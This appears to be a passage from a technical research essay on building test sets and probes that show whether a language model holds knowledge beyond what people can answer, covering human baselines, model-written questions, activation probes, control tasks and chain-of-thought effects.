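Some false statements are also easy to spot. A reader can reject "8,051 = 83 × 91" from the last digits alone, because 3 × 1 ends in 3 and 8,051 ends in 1. Asking whether the smaller factor ends in 3 avoids this problem. But primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the answer is "Yes" only about a quarter of the time, and a candidate that always answers "No" would score about 75%. Asking whether the factor ends in 1 or 3 makes "Yes" and "No" about equally common. The product's last digit doesn't help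 a reader answer this question, because the smaller factor could still have any of the four endings.

Gould and colleagues gave ten multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found that the choice of wrong options and their order strongly affected its score. So they ask each question many times, each time with the right answer and three wrong ones drawn from a pool of nine, in random order. They stop once the standard error of the score falls below 0.05, which takes about 100 repetitions for a question that the model gets right half the time. People would remember a question after a few repetitions, so researchers have to vary the options from one person to the next instead.

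### Four meanings of "people cannot"

"People cannot answer this" can mean that laypeople don't know the answer, that experts don't know it, that experts can't find it even with tools and time, or that nobody has found it yet. For example, someone without training in chemistry can't say whether a given reaction will work, but a chemist may be able to, either immediately or after a week with a library and some software. For some reactions, nobody has found out yet. A few paid volunteers are enough to show that laypeople don't know. Showing that experts don't know requires testing experts, and showing that they can't find out requires giving them tools and time. For questions nobody has answered, such as unsolved problems in mathematics, the evidence is a search of the literature or, if the question is about a future event, the fact that the event hasn't happened.

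The simulated human would probably be an expert with tools and time, though this is inferred from how models learn rather than measured. A model learns to predict text, so the person most worth simulating is whoever wrote it. Experts write most chemistry textbooks, and a page that contains a difficult question and its answer usually comes from someone who knew the answer or looked it up. An exam question comes from someone who also wrote the answer key. Later training on human ratings points in a similar direction, but less strongly, because raters often have guidelines and a search engine but only minutes for each answer. A prompt that looks like a forum post might lead the model to simulate someone less informed.

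A simulated expert can't know more than the model does. To report what a chemist would find in the library, the model must know what is in the library. If a model can work out what a program prints, it can give the same answer when simulating a person who ran the program. Questions with computed answers can therefore expose a simulated human who works unaided, but not one who has a computer.

If the simulated human has access to everything that humanity has found out so far, it can answer most of the kinds of questions in the table. It can answer questions about hidden records because someone wrote those records, and questions that need a fresh computation because someone with a computer could run it too (unless the computation is too large for anyone to have run). The remaining kinds are questions about events after the end of the training data, questions about new measurements, and problems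 built from solutions that people can't recover.

The model must still be able to answer questions that no person can. Christiano and colleagues suggest why it might, by comparing a successor to AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take much more compute to train. People might then have networks that predict biology well, but understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good. Where a laboratory can measure the protein, such a network could supply questions even at the strictest level. Christiano and colleagues use this thought experiment to show how hard their own problem is. Because it concerns future systems, it does not show how many such questions a language model can answer today.

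### Measuring what people can do

The best-known attempt to measure a limit of this kind is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts tried to write "Google-proof" questions, whose answers an outsider couldn't find online. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%. Guessing gives 25%, so the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

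When an expert disagreed with the answer key, either could be wrong. The experts recognized a clear mistake of their own in about a quarter of the disagreements, and discounting those brings agreement to 74%. Up to 26% of the keys could therefore be wrong, although many of the remaining disagreements were probably expert mistakes that nobody recognized. That is a high possible error rate for a set of labels, and other experts would likely make the same errors.

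GPQA Diamond is a cleaner subset of 198 questions. The experts who checked these agreed with the answer key, apart from some demonstrable slips, and at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. Selecting questions this way makes people look worse than they are. If three people guess on every question, they score 25% overall, but only 17% on the questions that at most one of them got right. If every question were equally hard and non-experts had a 34% chance on each, they would score 20% on the selected questions. A new group of non-experts would still score 34% on those questions, so the people whose answers were used to select them can't also provide the baseline.

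Models have since passed the experts on this subset. The UK government's evaluation page *GPQA* gives an expert baseline of 69.7% and a score of 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. By September 1, 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, had retired the benchmark as saturated, and the best score was 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. After a correction for guessing, the top model's score is about 94% and the experts' is about 60%, which would be a knowledge gap of 0.34.

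That looks large enough for choosing a probe, but the labels record what the question writers believed. A simulated human that imitates each question's writer would score 100%, even on questions the writer got wrong. The answers have also been public since 2023, so a model may have memorized them. GPQA's procedure for producing questions is now more useful than the questions themselves.

GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, and the experts earned an average of almost $100 an hour. Writing a question took roughly half an hour, and two other experts then spent about 15 minutes each on it. The three non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than 35 minutes on each question, so a low score was less likely to mean that they had just given up.

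Many researchers skip the human comparison. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of benchmark papers, found that 146 papers included a human baseline, meaning human performance on the same task, and 305 did not. Where a baseline exists, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's test. Readers can't interpret a score of 34% without this information.

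*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes existing baselines as biased and partial, and proposes rescaling them to the world population. This would make claims like "better than most people" more exact. But the world population is the wrong baseline for choosing a probe, because the average person is a poor stand-in for the expert whom the model probably imitates.

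The number of experts tested matters even when each of them is good. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions about explanations in chemistry. Their average score was 73.3%, but on 94.0% of the questions at least five of the eight chose the labeled answer. A simulated human that reports the consensus of chemists would do far better than a typical chemist. Specialization can also raise scores, and one of the eight scored 94.1% within his own field. A researcher who tests one chemist from the wrong specialty could easily conclude that experts cannot answer a question that most specialists find routine.

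The same study gives a rough idea of how few deciding questions an ordinary benchmark may contain. Fewer than five chemists chose the labeled answer on 36 questions. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, but 125 were on questions that at least five chemists got right. The other 15 were among the 36, so the model got 21 of those right. These 21 questions are 3.5% of the set, and some may be lucky guesses or have wrong labels.

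People's tools now include language models. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent in the comparison ran on. The stronger of the two people beat the agent on most tasks. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can replace an assisted worker, but it can't show that a model can answer a question people cannot, because the people can ask the model. A test for choosing questions that people cannot answer has to exclude AI assistants. That is harder than it was in 2023, since search engines now often show AI-written answers above their results.

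### People who are confidently wrong

A researcher can need far fewer questions when people share a false belief than when they guess. Suppose the model's belief is right 95% of the time. If people guess, the simulated human is right 50% of the time, so each question a candidate answers correctly multiplies the odds that it is the model's belief, rather than the simulated human, by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If people share a misconception, the simulated human might be right only 5% of the time, and each correct answer multiplies the odds by 19. Two correct answers then multiply the odds by 361. It takes ten correct answers to reach that level on questions where people guess.

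Shared misconceptions are harder to find than ignorance, at least among experts. On 414 questions in ChemExplain, two or three of the chemists answered wrong, and in 77.5% of those cases they chose different wrong options. Their mistakes mostly came from gaps in each chemist's knowledge. Well-known misconceptions among laypeople are easier to collect, but they are well known because somebody has corrected them in print, and a simulated expert would have read the correction.

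When experts agree on an answer that differs from the label, the label may be wrong. *ChemExplain* uses this reasoning to defend its labels, arguing that if another option were just as good, the chemists who missed the labeled answer would have converged on it. The questions that could be most informative about a probe are therefore also the ones whose labels look most suspicious. A researcher can keep such a question if an independent check, such as a program or a measurement, contradicts the experts. If the label is another expert's opinion, the evidence doesn't show who is mistaken.

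Automatically cleaning a question set could remove useful questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flag potentially invalid questions by looking for unusual response patterns, since nobody can check thousands of questions by hand. This makes sense for an ordinary benchmark, but a question on which the best-informed people do worst may look faulty even if it is exactly what the researcher wants. Someone who can recheck the labels should review flagged questions before any are removed.

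### Letting models write the questions

People struggle to write questions that they can't answer themselves, and experts are expensive. A model might do better because it can write thousands of questions and check whether it can answer them. SKATE, the contest by Gould and colleagues, tests this idea with other models answering in place of people.

The game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes a short Python program and the other models have to predict what it prints. Each model has three attempts to produce a valid question. Its program must run without errors, and it must supply nine different wrong answers to serve as options. The question must also differ enough from the model's earlier ones, as measured by text similarity, so that a model can't win by reusing the same kind of question. The program runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment, and its output is the right answer,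 so the model that wrote the question doesn't decide what is correct.

All the models then answer all the questions, including their own. The prompt offers a point for a valid question and a point for every question answered correctly, and tells each model to write the hardest puzzle it can reliably solve. It suggests aiming for questions on which the author will score between 60% and 80%. From the second round on, a model also sees its past questions and its scores on them. (Other versions of the game showed more or less of the history, with little effect on the ranking.)

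Six models from 2024 and 2025 played the full game. Gould and colleagues ranked them with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games that starts every player at 25. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead with 30.7, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 25.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 24.7 and GPT-4o with 24.1. Two smaller Claude models came last, with just under 22. Three of the six began by writing questions they couldn't answer themselves. Over the game, most models' questions moved closer to the intended difficulty, and the two Sonnet models' questions became harder for their rivals.

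Some questions separated the players almost completely. On one, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were always right, while the other four players were right 5% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, so those players were reliably wrong, as people are when they share a misconception.

The evidence that models can write questions in their own favor is weaker. Gould and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model that wrote them scored above 55%. On the remaining questions, four of the six models did better relative to their rivals on their own questions than they did on average, and a fifth came close. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote no questions that it answered well enough to keep. But the filter removes the questions that a model wrote and then failed, and keeps those that only its rivals failed, so some advantage would appear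 even if the models had no special skill. A fairer test would use new, unfiltered questions.

Another result may be more useful for building a question set. The four weaker models played a game without the two Sonnet models, which then answered the questions from that game. The resulting ranking put both Sonnet models in the right order, and it hardly changed when they later joined and wrote questions too. The weaker models could write these questions because the answers came from the sandbox rather than the author. People could also write questions that they can't answer, as long as a machine or an event supplies the correct answer.

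*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has models criticize each other's answers when no program can check them. A model writes a mathematical question along with its own answer, and the question counts only if that answer survives criticism from every other model. Each criticism must be specific, such as a counterexample to one step. A panel of other models judges the claim, and if the panel disagrees, people decide on that one claim without having to follow the whole solution. The method gave stable rankings of eight models, even when weaker models replaced the human judges.

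Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism doesn't make an answer correct. This test may be good enough for ranking models, but it is risky for choosing a probe, because the labels will keep any error that critics miss or that people can't recognize when a critic points it out. Both kinds of error are likely to match what people would believe, which favors the simulated human.

### People as the rivals

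SKATE could supply deciding questions if people replaced the rival models, but its tasks would have to change first. Gould and colleagues note that a model able to run code solves their puzzles trivially, and a person with a laptop can do the same. The puzzles could still expose a simulated human who works without a computer. To produce questions that people with computers cannot answer, the model would have to ask about upcoming events or unpublished measurements, and scoring would have to wait until the answers were known.

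The model that wrote the question also needs to answer it in a fresh session, without its notes. A model that multiplies two large primes can read the factors from its notes even if it can't factor the product. If the game rewarded questions that people fail, a model could easily win with such puzzles without knowing anything that people don't.

Feedback would be slower because people need days, whereas a model can receive its rivals' scores after every round. The questions would therefore have to come in batches of perhaps fifty. After each batch, the author would learn which questions had stumped people and write more of that type. The last batch would go to new people, and the researcher would keep every question in it.

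Measuring each question as precisely as SKATE does would be too expensive. Choosing between two candidates at a gap of 0.4 takes 231 questions. If each answer takes 35 minutes at $100 an hour, one person per question costs about $13,500. A hundred people per question, enough for a standard error of 0.05, would cost about $1.3 million. Since the choice of a probe depends on the average over all the questions, one person per question is usually the better use of money, provided that the questions are spread across many people and not just two or three.

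The researcher can also ask the model to predict how people will answer. The simulated human depends on the model's representation of people, which may be wrong, so real people's answers are only a guide to how the simulated human will answer. If the model represents experts as unable to answer a question that they find easy, the simulated human will miss it too. The prediction can't replace the human test, because the model's output may not match its internal representation of people. But if the model predicts a particular wrong answer and most experts then give it, the simulated human should be confidently wrong on that question.

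## Testing whether the model holds the answer

The model must be able to answer a deciding question, but asking it the question is an imperfect test of whether it holds the answer. The model may have the information and still answer wrongly. It may also reach the right answer after several pages of reasoning without having had the information when it first read the question.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a clear case of the first problem. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, sets of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered "Yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

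The probabilities behind those answers held much more information. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. The margin is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". In 88.7% of pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger margin. (This fraction is the AUC, or AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.) The model still answered "Yes" to every question because all 1,200 margins were above zero. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff from zero to a value fitted on other questions, accuracy rose to 81%.

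The second problem arises with questions that take many steps. A model asked for the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143 can work through a series of multiplications in writing and reach 111. That doesn't mean its activations represented the statement "the remainder is 111" as true when it first read it. A probe applied at that point might find nothing, even though the model answers the question correctly. The test therefore has to measure whether the model holds the answer at the point where the probe will read its activations.

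### Asking, sampling, prompting and fine-tuning

Tests differ in how much help they give the model. Success with little help is convincing evidence that the model holds the answer, because hardly anything else could have produced it. Tests that give more help can find knowledge that the others miss, so failing them is stronger evidence that the model lacks the answer. But the help may account for part of a success.

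The simplest test is to ask the model for an immediate answer with no written reasoning. If accuracy on a group of questions is well above chance, the model has the information and can use it within one forward pass (one run of the network over its input). A model can fail for many reasons besides not knowing the answer. Villuri and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "Yes" nor "No". When they asked a 4-billion-parameter model to reply "A" or "B" instead, one arrangement of the options gave an AUC of 0.03, which means that the model had the right verdicts but attached them to the wrong letters.

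Scoring the margin instead of the written word avoids the problem of missing replies, and an AUC far below 0.5 shows that the letters are swapped. If half the statements are true, the researcher can also set the cutoff at the median margin, which requires no labels. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this cutoff gave 81%, the same as the fitted cutoff.

Repeated sampling asks the same question many times with some randomness in the choice of words. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,000 times on each of about 1,700 questions about obscure facts. The models' answers without randomness were right on 21.2% of the questions, and their most common sampled answers on 22.0%. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right on 44.3%, but much of that difference may come from lucky guesses. Sampling is good evidence of knowledge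 when the right answer comes up often, and more often than any alternative. A single right answer in a thousand is weak evidence, especially on a yes/no question, where random guessing would almost certainly produce one.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a variant that gives the model the first token of the answer, a word or piece of a word, and leaves it to produce the rest. The token may help only by narrowing the options, so the test also tries wrong first tokens that belong to answers of the same type and were about equally likely beforehand. If the model completes the answer correctly only after the right first token, it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which found that frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by storing them. Direct questions may therefore underestimate what even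 strong models know.

Burns's thought experiment can also be run as a test by putting solved examples in the prompt before the new question. If the model had been imitating an ordinary person, the examples may lead it to stop. On the logic test, four worked examples raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81.9%. They hardly improved its ranking of the conclusions (the AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.893), but they moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the cutoff to almost exactly on it. So the examples mostly brought out a judgment that the model was already making.

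Examples in the prompt can also teach the model a method, or show that most answers of this kind are "No". A second prompt with the same questions but randomly assigned answers helps separate these effects, because it keeps the format and removes the information. If the model fails even with correct examples, it may lack the answer, or it may have assumed that whoever wrote the examples got them right by luck.

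Researchers can fine-tune the model on questions with correct answers, then test it on new ones. The significance of a correct answer depends on the kind of question. Learning who wrote 500 novels doesn't tell a model who wrote another, so if it names that author correctly, it almost certainly held the fact before fine-tuning. Training on 500 short programs and their outputs may improve the model's ability to trace programs, so a correct answer about a new program may rely partly on skill gained in training. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling what it knew. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on new facts led a model to give wrong answers about facts it had known before. They also cite results suggesting that a fine-tuned model may still encode facts that it fails to recall.

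Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so a probe may not find in one version of the model the knowledge that the other version has shown. If the model gives the right answers only after fine-tuning, the researcher has to look for candidates in the fine-tuned model.

### Knowledge that does not reach the output

The most permissive test is a supervised probe, which the researcher fits on activations with trusted labels and then tests on held-out questions. It comes closest to testing what a deciding question requires, which is that the activations contain the answer. It also sets a rough upper limit for methods like CCS, because a linear probe that searches the same activations without labels is unlikely to find an answer that a well-fitted linear probe with labels can't find.

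Gekhman and colleagues used such a probe to ask whether models know more facts than they express. They define knowledge through a ranking. For each question, they collect correct answers, including different wordings of the same answer, and plausible wrong ones. Some function of the model then gives every answer a score, and

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

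K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording to save computation. External knowledge is K computed from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge is K computed from its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is clearly higher than every external K.

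One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
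| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so if it were used to classify statements one at a time, it would label every answer false, including the right one. A K of 1 therefore shows that the information is enough to pick the right answer from a list, but not that the model marks that answer as true. A test for choosing between candidates on facts like these should have each candidate pick from several options instead of judging statements one at a time.

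The full study used four kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database: who a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Questions about these facts have a single answer that is hard to guess. The researchers used the 1,000 sampled answers as the plausible options and added the correct answer whenever the model had not produced it. A different model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each answer with the database. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimate that it was right more than 99% of the time. They fitted the probe on 2,000 other questions.

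The probe had a higher K than the best of three output scores for every model and every kind of fact. The probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

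Luck is unlikely to explain that 9%, because the published counts for the marriage questions work out to more than 200 answers per question, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. It is harder to rule out that the probe may have partly recognized the database's way of writing names, since in these cases the correct answer came from the database and the wrong answers came from the model. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this. The practical gain was also small, as using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list by hand raised it to 32.0%.

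Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a gap in the same direction on multiple-choice tests. Probes fitted with labels were more accurate than the answers of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also fitted probes to predict which answer the model would give, and these often exceeded 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contain the answer the model will give as well as the correct one. For a capable model, these are the same on most questions, so a researcher who claims to have found knowledge beyond the output should look at the questions the model gets wrong.

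Villuri and colleagues applied a probe to the 82 of 1,200 logic questions that their 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. The probe gave the correct verdict on 52, compared with about 41 expected by chance. So the model's answers left out some of its knowledge, but not much. The researchers argue that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. On the smallest model, the probe's AUC was 0.964 and the margin's was 0.887. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the two were almost equal, at 0.989 and 0.980.

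This is a fair objection to studies that compare a probe with the model's written answers, but it applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' result. K depends only on how the answers to one question are ranked, and moving a cutoff doesn't change the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the probe with the model's probability of calling an answer correct, which is close to Villuri and colleagues' margin. The tasks may account for the difference, since the logic questions give the model all the premises, while the factual questions require it to recall an obscure fact. Both studies support asking the model to judge a proposed answer before fitting a probe. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the score from this judgment beat the other two output scores in every setting.

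*LUMOS* (2026) criticizes both output tests and probes for rarely comparing their conclusions with the model's training data. When that data is public, a researcher can search it for the fact. If a probe appears to find the author of a book that the data never mentions, an error in the probe or the label is a likelier explanation than the model holding the answer.

### When the probe works out the answer

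A probe trained with labels may have learned to compute the answer itself. For example, the activations for the statement "83 is larger than 79" might contain the size of each number but not the result of comparing them. A linear probe can give the first size a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, so that the total is positive exactly when the statement is true. The probe has then made the comparison, and its perfect score shows only that the activations contain the two sizes.

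Keeping the probe small limits what it can compute on its own. A linear probe can subtract, but it can't tell whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even) if the activations only encode each number's parity separately. A probe with an extra layer can, so its success wouldn't show whether the model had compared the parities itself.

Linear probes can still memorize a lot. One with 4,096 input activations and a constant can fit almost any true-or-false labeling of 4,000 examples, even a random one. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 4,000 examples, two answers for each of 2,000 questions. Accuracy on the training questions is therefore meaningless, and the test questions must not share facts with them. The researchers removed overlapping questions, and for questions about marriage, they also checked that a person asked about in one set was not the answer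 in the other.

A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 for probes of grammar. For questions about novels, a researcher could toss a coin for each author, label every statement about that author "true" or "false" accordingly, train a probe on some of the statements, and test it on new ones about the same authors. The model can't have learned the coin tosses, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorizing each author's label. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the 90% is weak evidence that the model holds the answers. It would be much stronger evidence if the probe scored 52% on the random labels.

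The probe that subtracts one number from another would pass a control task, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The researcher therefore also has to find out how much of the answer is available without the model's work. Villuri and colleagues tried to identify valid conclusions from the words they shared with the premises, which gave an AUC of 0.759, and from the output of a separate text-encoding model, which gave 0.642. The probe reached 0.964. A probe on the same model still reached 0.817 when the model saw only the conclusion, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped the roles, the probe reached only 0.592 if the model saw just the conclusion, and 0.915 if it also saw the premises.

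They then built a task with no such clues. An ant moves around a grid in two to six steps, and the model judges a statement about its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path in the set, so true and false statements look alike, and a probe that sees only the statement scores exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three steps, a probe on the smallest model had an AUC of 0.704. On paths of four to six steps, it reached only 0.581, despite having 1,600 training examples. The low score on the longer paths shows that fitting a probe doesn't automatically produce a high score.

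On the logic questions, the probe's AUC was at most 0.60 in the first four layers and rose to about 0.95 by layer 16. This suggests that the model worked out the verdict as it processed the text, although it may also have needed more than a few layers to combine the premises in a form that any probe could use.

Probe results need even more careful interpretation when the model writes the text itself. When Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the AUC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without examining the network's internals.

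The last safeguard is to test whether a probe transfers to new types of questions. The logic set contained 30 patterns of argument, and the researchers fitted each probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one. A trick that works for one pattern will often fail on another, so good transfer is evidence that the probe has found something more general. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may represent answers to different types of questions in different directions.

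These controls matter most for easy computations, such as comparing two numbers, because the probe may do the entire computation itself. They matter less for questions the probe could not answer alone. No probe can work out whom a stranger married, and no linear probe can factor a large number, so if the labels and wording are clean, success on such questions has to come from the model.

### Before and after written reasoning

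In one forward pass, a model processes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more text to process but doesn't add layers. When a model writes out its reasoning, usually called its chain of thought, it feeds each new word back in as input, so a thousand words of reasoning give it a thousand passes in a row. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model loses without this chain. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of layers can reach. It proves that replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content keeps accuracy at or below the ceiling, however the model was trained.

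One test task resembles tracking a series of shuffles of five cards. The model reads a list of shuffles drawn from a set of 60 and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as all of them in order. A guess is right 1 time in 60. Small models trained to write down the running result solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased the reasoning before the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models trained without written reasoning could handle only short lists, although those with more layers handled somewhat longer ones.

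The theorem describes what happens as the input grows, so finding out which particular problems a given model can solve in one pass requires measurement. In tests by He and colleagues, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answered problems from MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points, so the models couldn't solve most of the problems they could otherwise solve.

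Larger models can do more at once. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported tests of this in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, it solved 45%. When he added meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer, it solved 51%. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. The gain is consistent with He and colleagues' theorem, which limits what a model with a fixed number of layers can compute at best. Filler lets a model do more work in parallel, which can help if the model is still below that limit.

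A probe applied after the model has finished its reasoning chain may only be detecting an answer that the chain already states. He et al. prove that once the chain is complete, one more shallow computation is enough to extract the answer. In their experiments, shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. When they kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

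A person could read it there too, so the simulated human may well give the right answer. A question that was deciding before the reasoning can then stop being one. To check, the researcher has to show people the same reasoning and ask for their verdict. The reading point determines both what the model must know and what people are allowed to see:

| Where the researcher reads the activations | What the model can have used | Questions that count |
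|---|---|---|
| After the statement, with no reasoning | Its memory and one forward pass | Those it answers correctly under these conditions and people can't answer |
| After filler or a repeated question | One forward pass with more room for parallel work | The same, plus any that it answers only with the extra text |
| After its written reasoning | Many passes in a row | Those it answers after reasoning and people can't answer even with the reasoning in front of them |

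Burns and colleagues' method reads activations from a statement that includes an answer but no reasoning, which corresponds to the first row. By this measure, Opus 4.5 would know the answers to about 45% of Greenblatt's problems, regardless of how many more it could solve by writing out its reasoning. This figure is approximate because judging a proposed answer may be easier or harder than producing one. Using the score after reasoning would overstate the knowledge gap and lead the researcher to collect too few labels.

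### Confidence on questions that have no answer

Looking for the statements on which a probe is most confident would be an easier way to locate knowledge, because it would take no labels. Burns's proposed test without labels also treats confidence as a sign of knowledge. But confidence is a sign of knowledge only if scores stay near the middle when there is nothing to know.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this using Llama 3.1 70B without written reasoning. They mixed solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, half of them correct, with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and value judgments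 in between.

The methods without labels included CCS and a form of prompting in which the model's own earlier answers serve as examples. Easy-to-hard methods learn from labels on an easier task, in this case deciding which of two numbers is larger, and then move to the harder one. Some methods combined the two approaches. (The same paper also tests what happens when a text has some feature more prominent than truth.)

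The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. It says nothing about whether the scores are close together or far apart. For that they used relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G is the set of scores on the mathematics, and P is the set of scores on the political claims. Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread, and μ is their average. Suppose correct solutions score +1 and incorrect ones −1. Relative confidence is then 100% if all the political claims score 0, and 50% if half of them score +1 and half −1. If the averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones.

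Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60% relative confidence. The prompting method that reused the model's answers ranked the solutions well but also gave confident scores to the political claims. CCS failed differently, by sorting the statements by which of the two collections they came from. This also lowers relative confidence. If every political claim scored 2 in the example above, their spread would be zero, but relative confidence would be only 33%. A low value can therefore mean either that the political scores are spread out or that they form their own cluster.

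Either fault would mislead a researcher who keeps the most confident statements as ones the model knows. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, about half of the statements kept from an equal mixture would be political and have no answer. If the political claims clustered at one extreme, the share might be even higher.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and the large difference between the two collections may have made it easy for CCS to sort statements by source. The experiment also didn't include factual questions beyond the model's ability, which differ from value judgments. Still, if a method gives firm verdicts where no fact exists, there is little reason to trust its firm verdicts elsewhere. A probe fitted with labels did much better when the researchers gave it a target of 0.5 for the political claims. But they had to identify the statements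 that had no answer, which the search for confident statements was supposed to do.

### A sequence of tests with separate labels

Locating knowledge therefore takes labels, and so does choosing a candidate. If the same labels serve both purposes, the choice is biased towards whatever helped to select the questions. The following sequence keeps them apart:

1. Before running any test, the researcher divides the questions into a pool for locating knowledge and a pool for choosing a candidate. Questions from the same document or template go into the same pool, and the second pool stays closed.
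2. With the first pool, the researcher asks for direct answers at the planned reading point and scores the margins. If the model does well on a type of question, there is no need for the more elaborate tests of that type.
3. Where direct answers fail, the researcher adds solved examples to the prompt and compares them with randomly labeled ones. Fine-tuning comes next, provided that the search for candidates can use the fine-tuned model.
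4. If these tests fail too, the researcher fits a linear probe on part of the first pool and picks its layer there. The rest of the pool, including some types of question that the probe has not seen, shows whether it works. Control tasks and tests with the premises hidden show how much the probe did itself.
5. The researcher estimates what share of each type the model knows, tests people on the same types and decides which types to keep.
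6. Only then does the researcher open the second pool and compare the candidates, using every question of the chosen types. The model's answers to individual questions play no part in deciding which ones to keep.

The estimate in step 5 is rough unless the first pool is large. If the model is right on 80% of 200 balanced yes/no questions, the share it knows, corrected for guessing, is 60%, with a 95% range of about 49% to 71%. The researcher should plan the second pool around the lower figure, because a smaller gap requires more labels.

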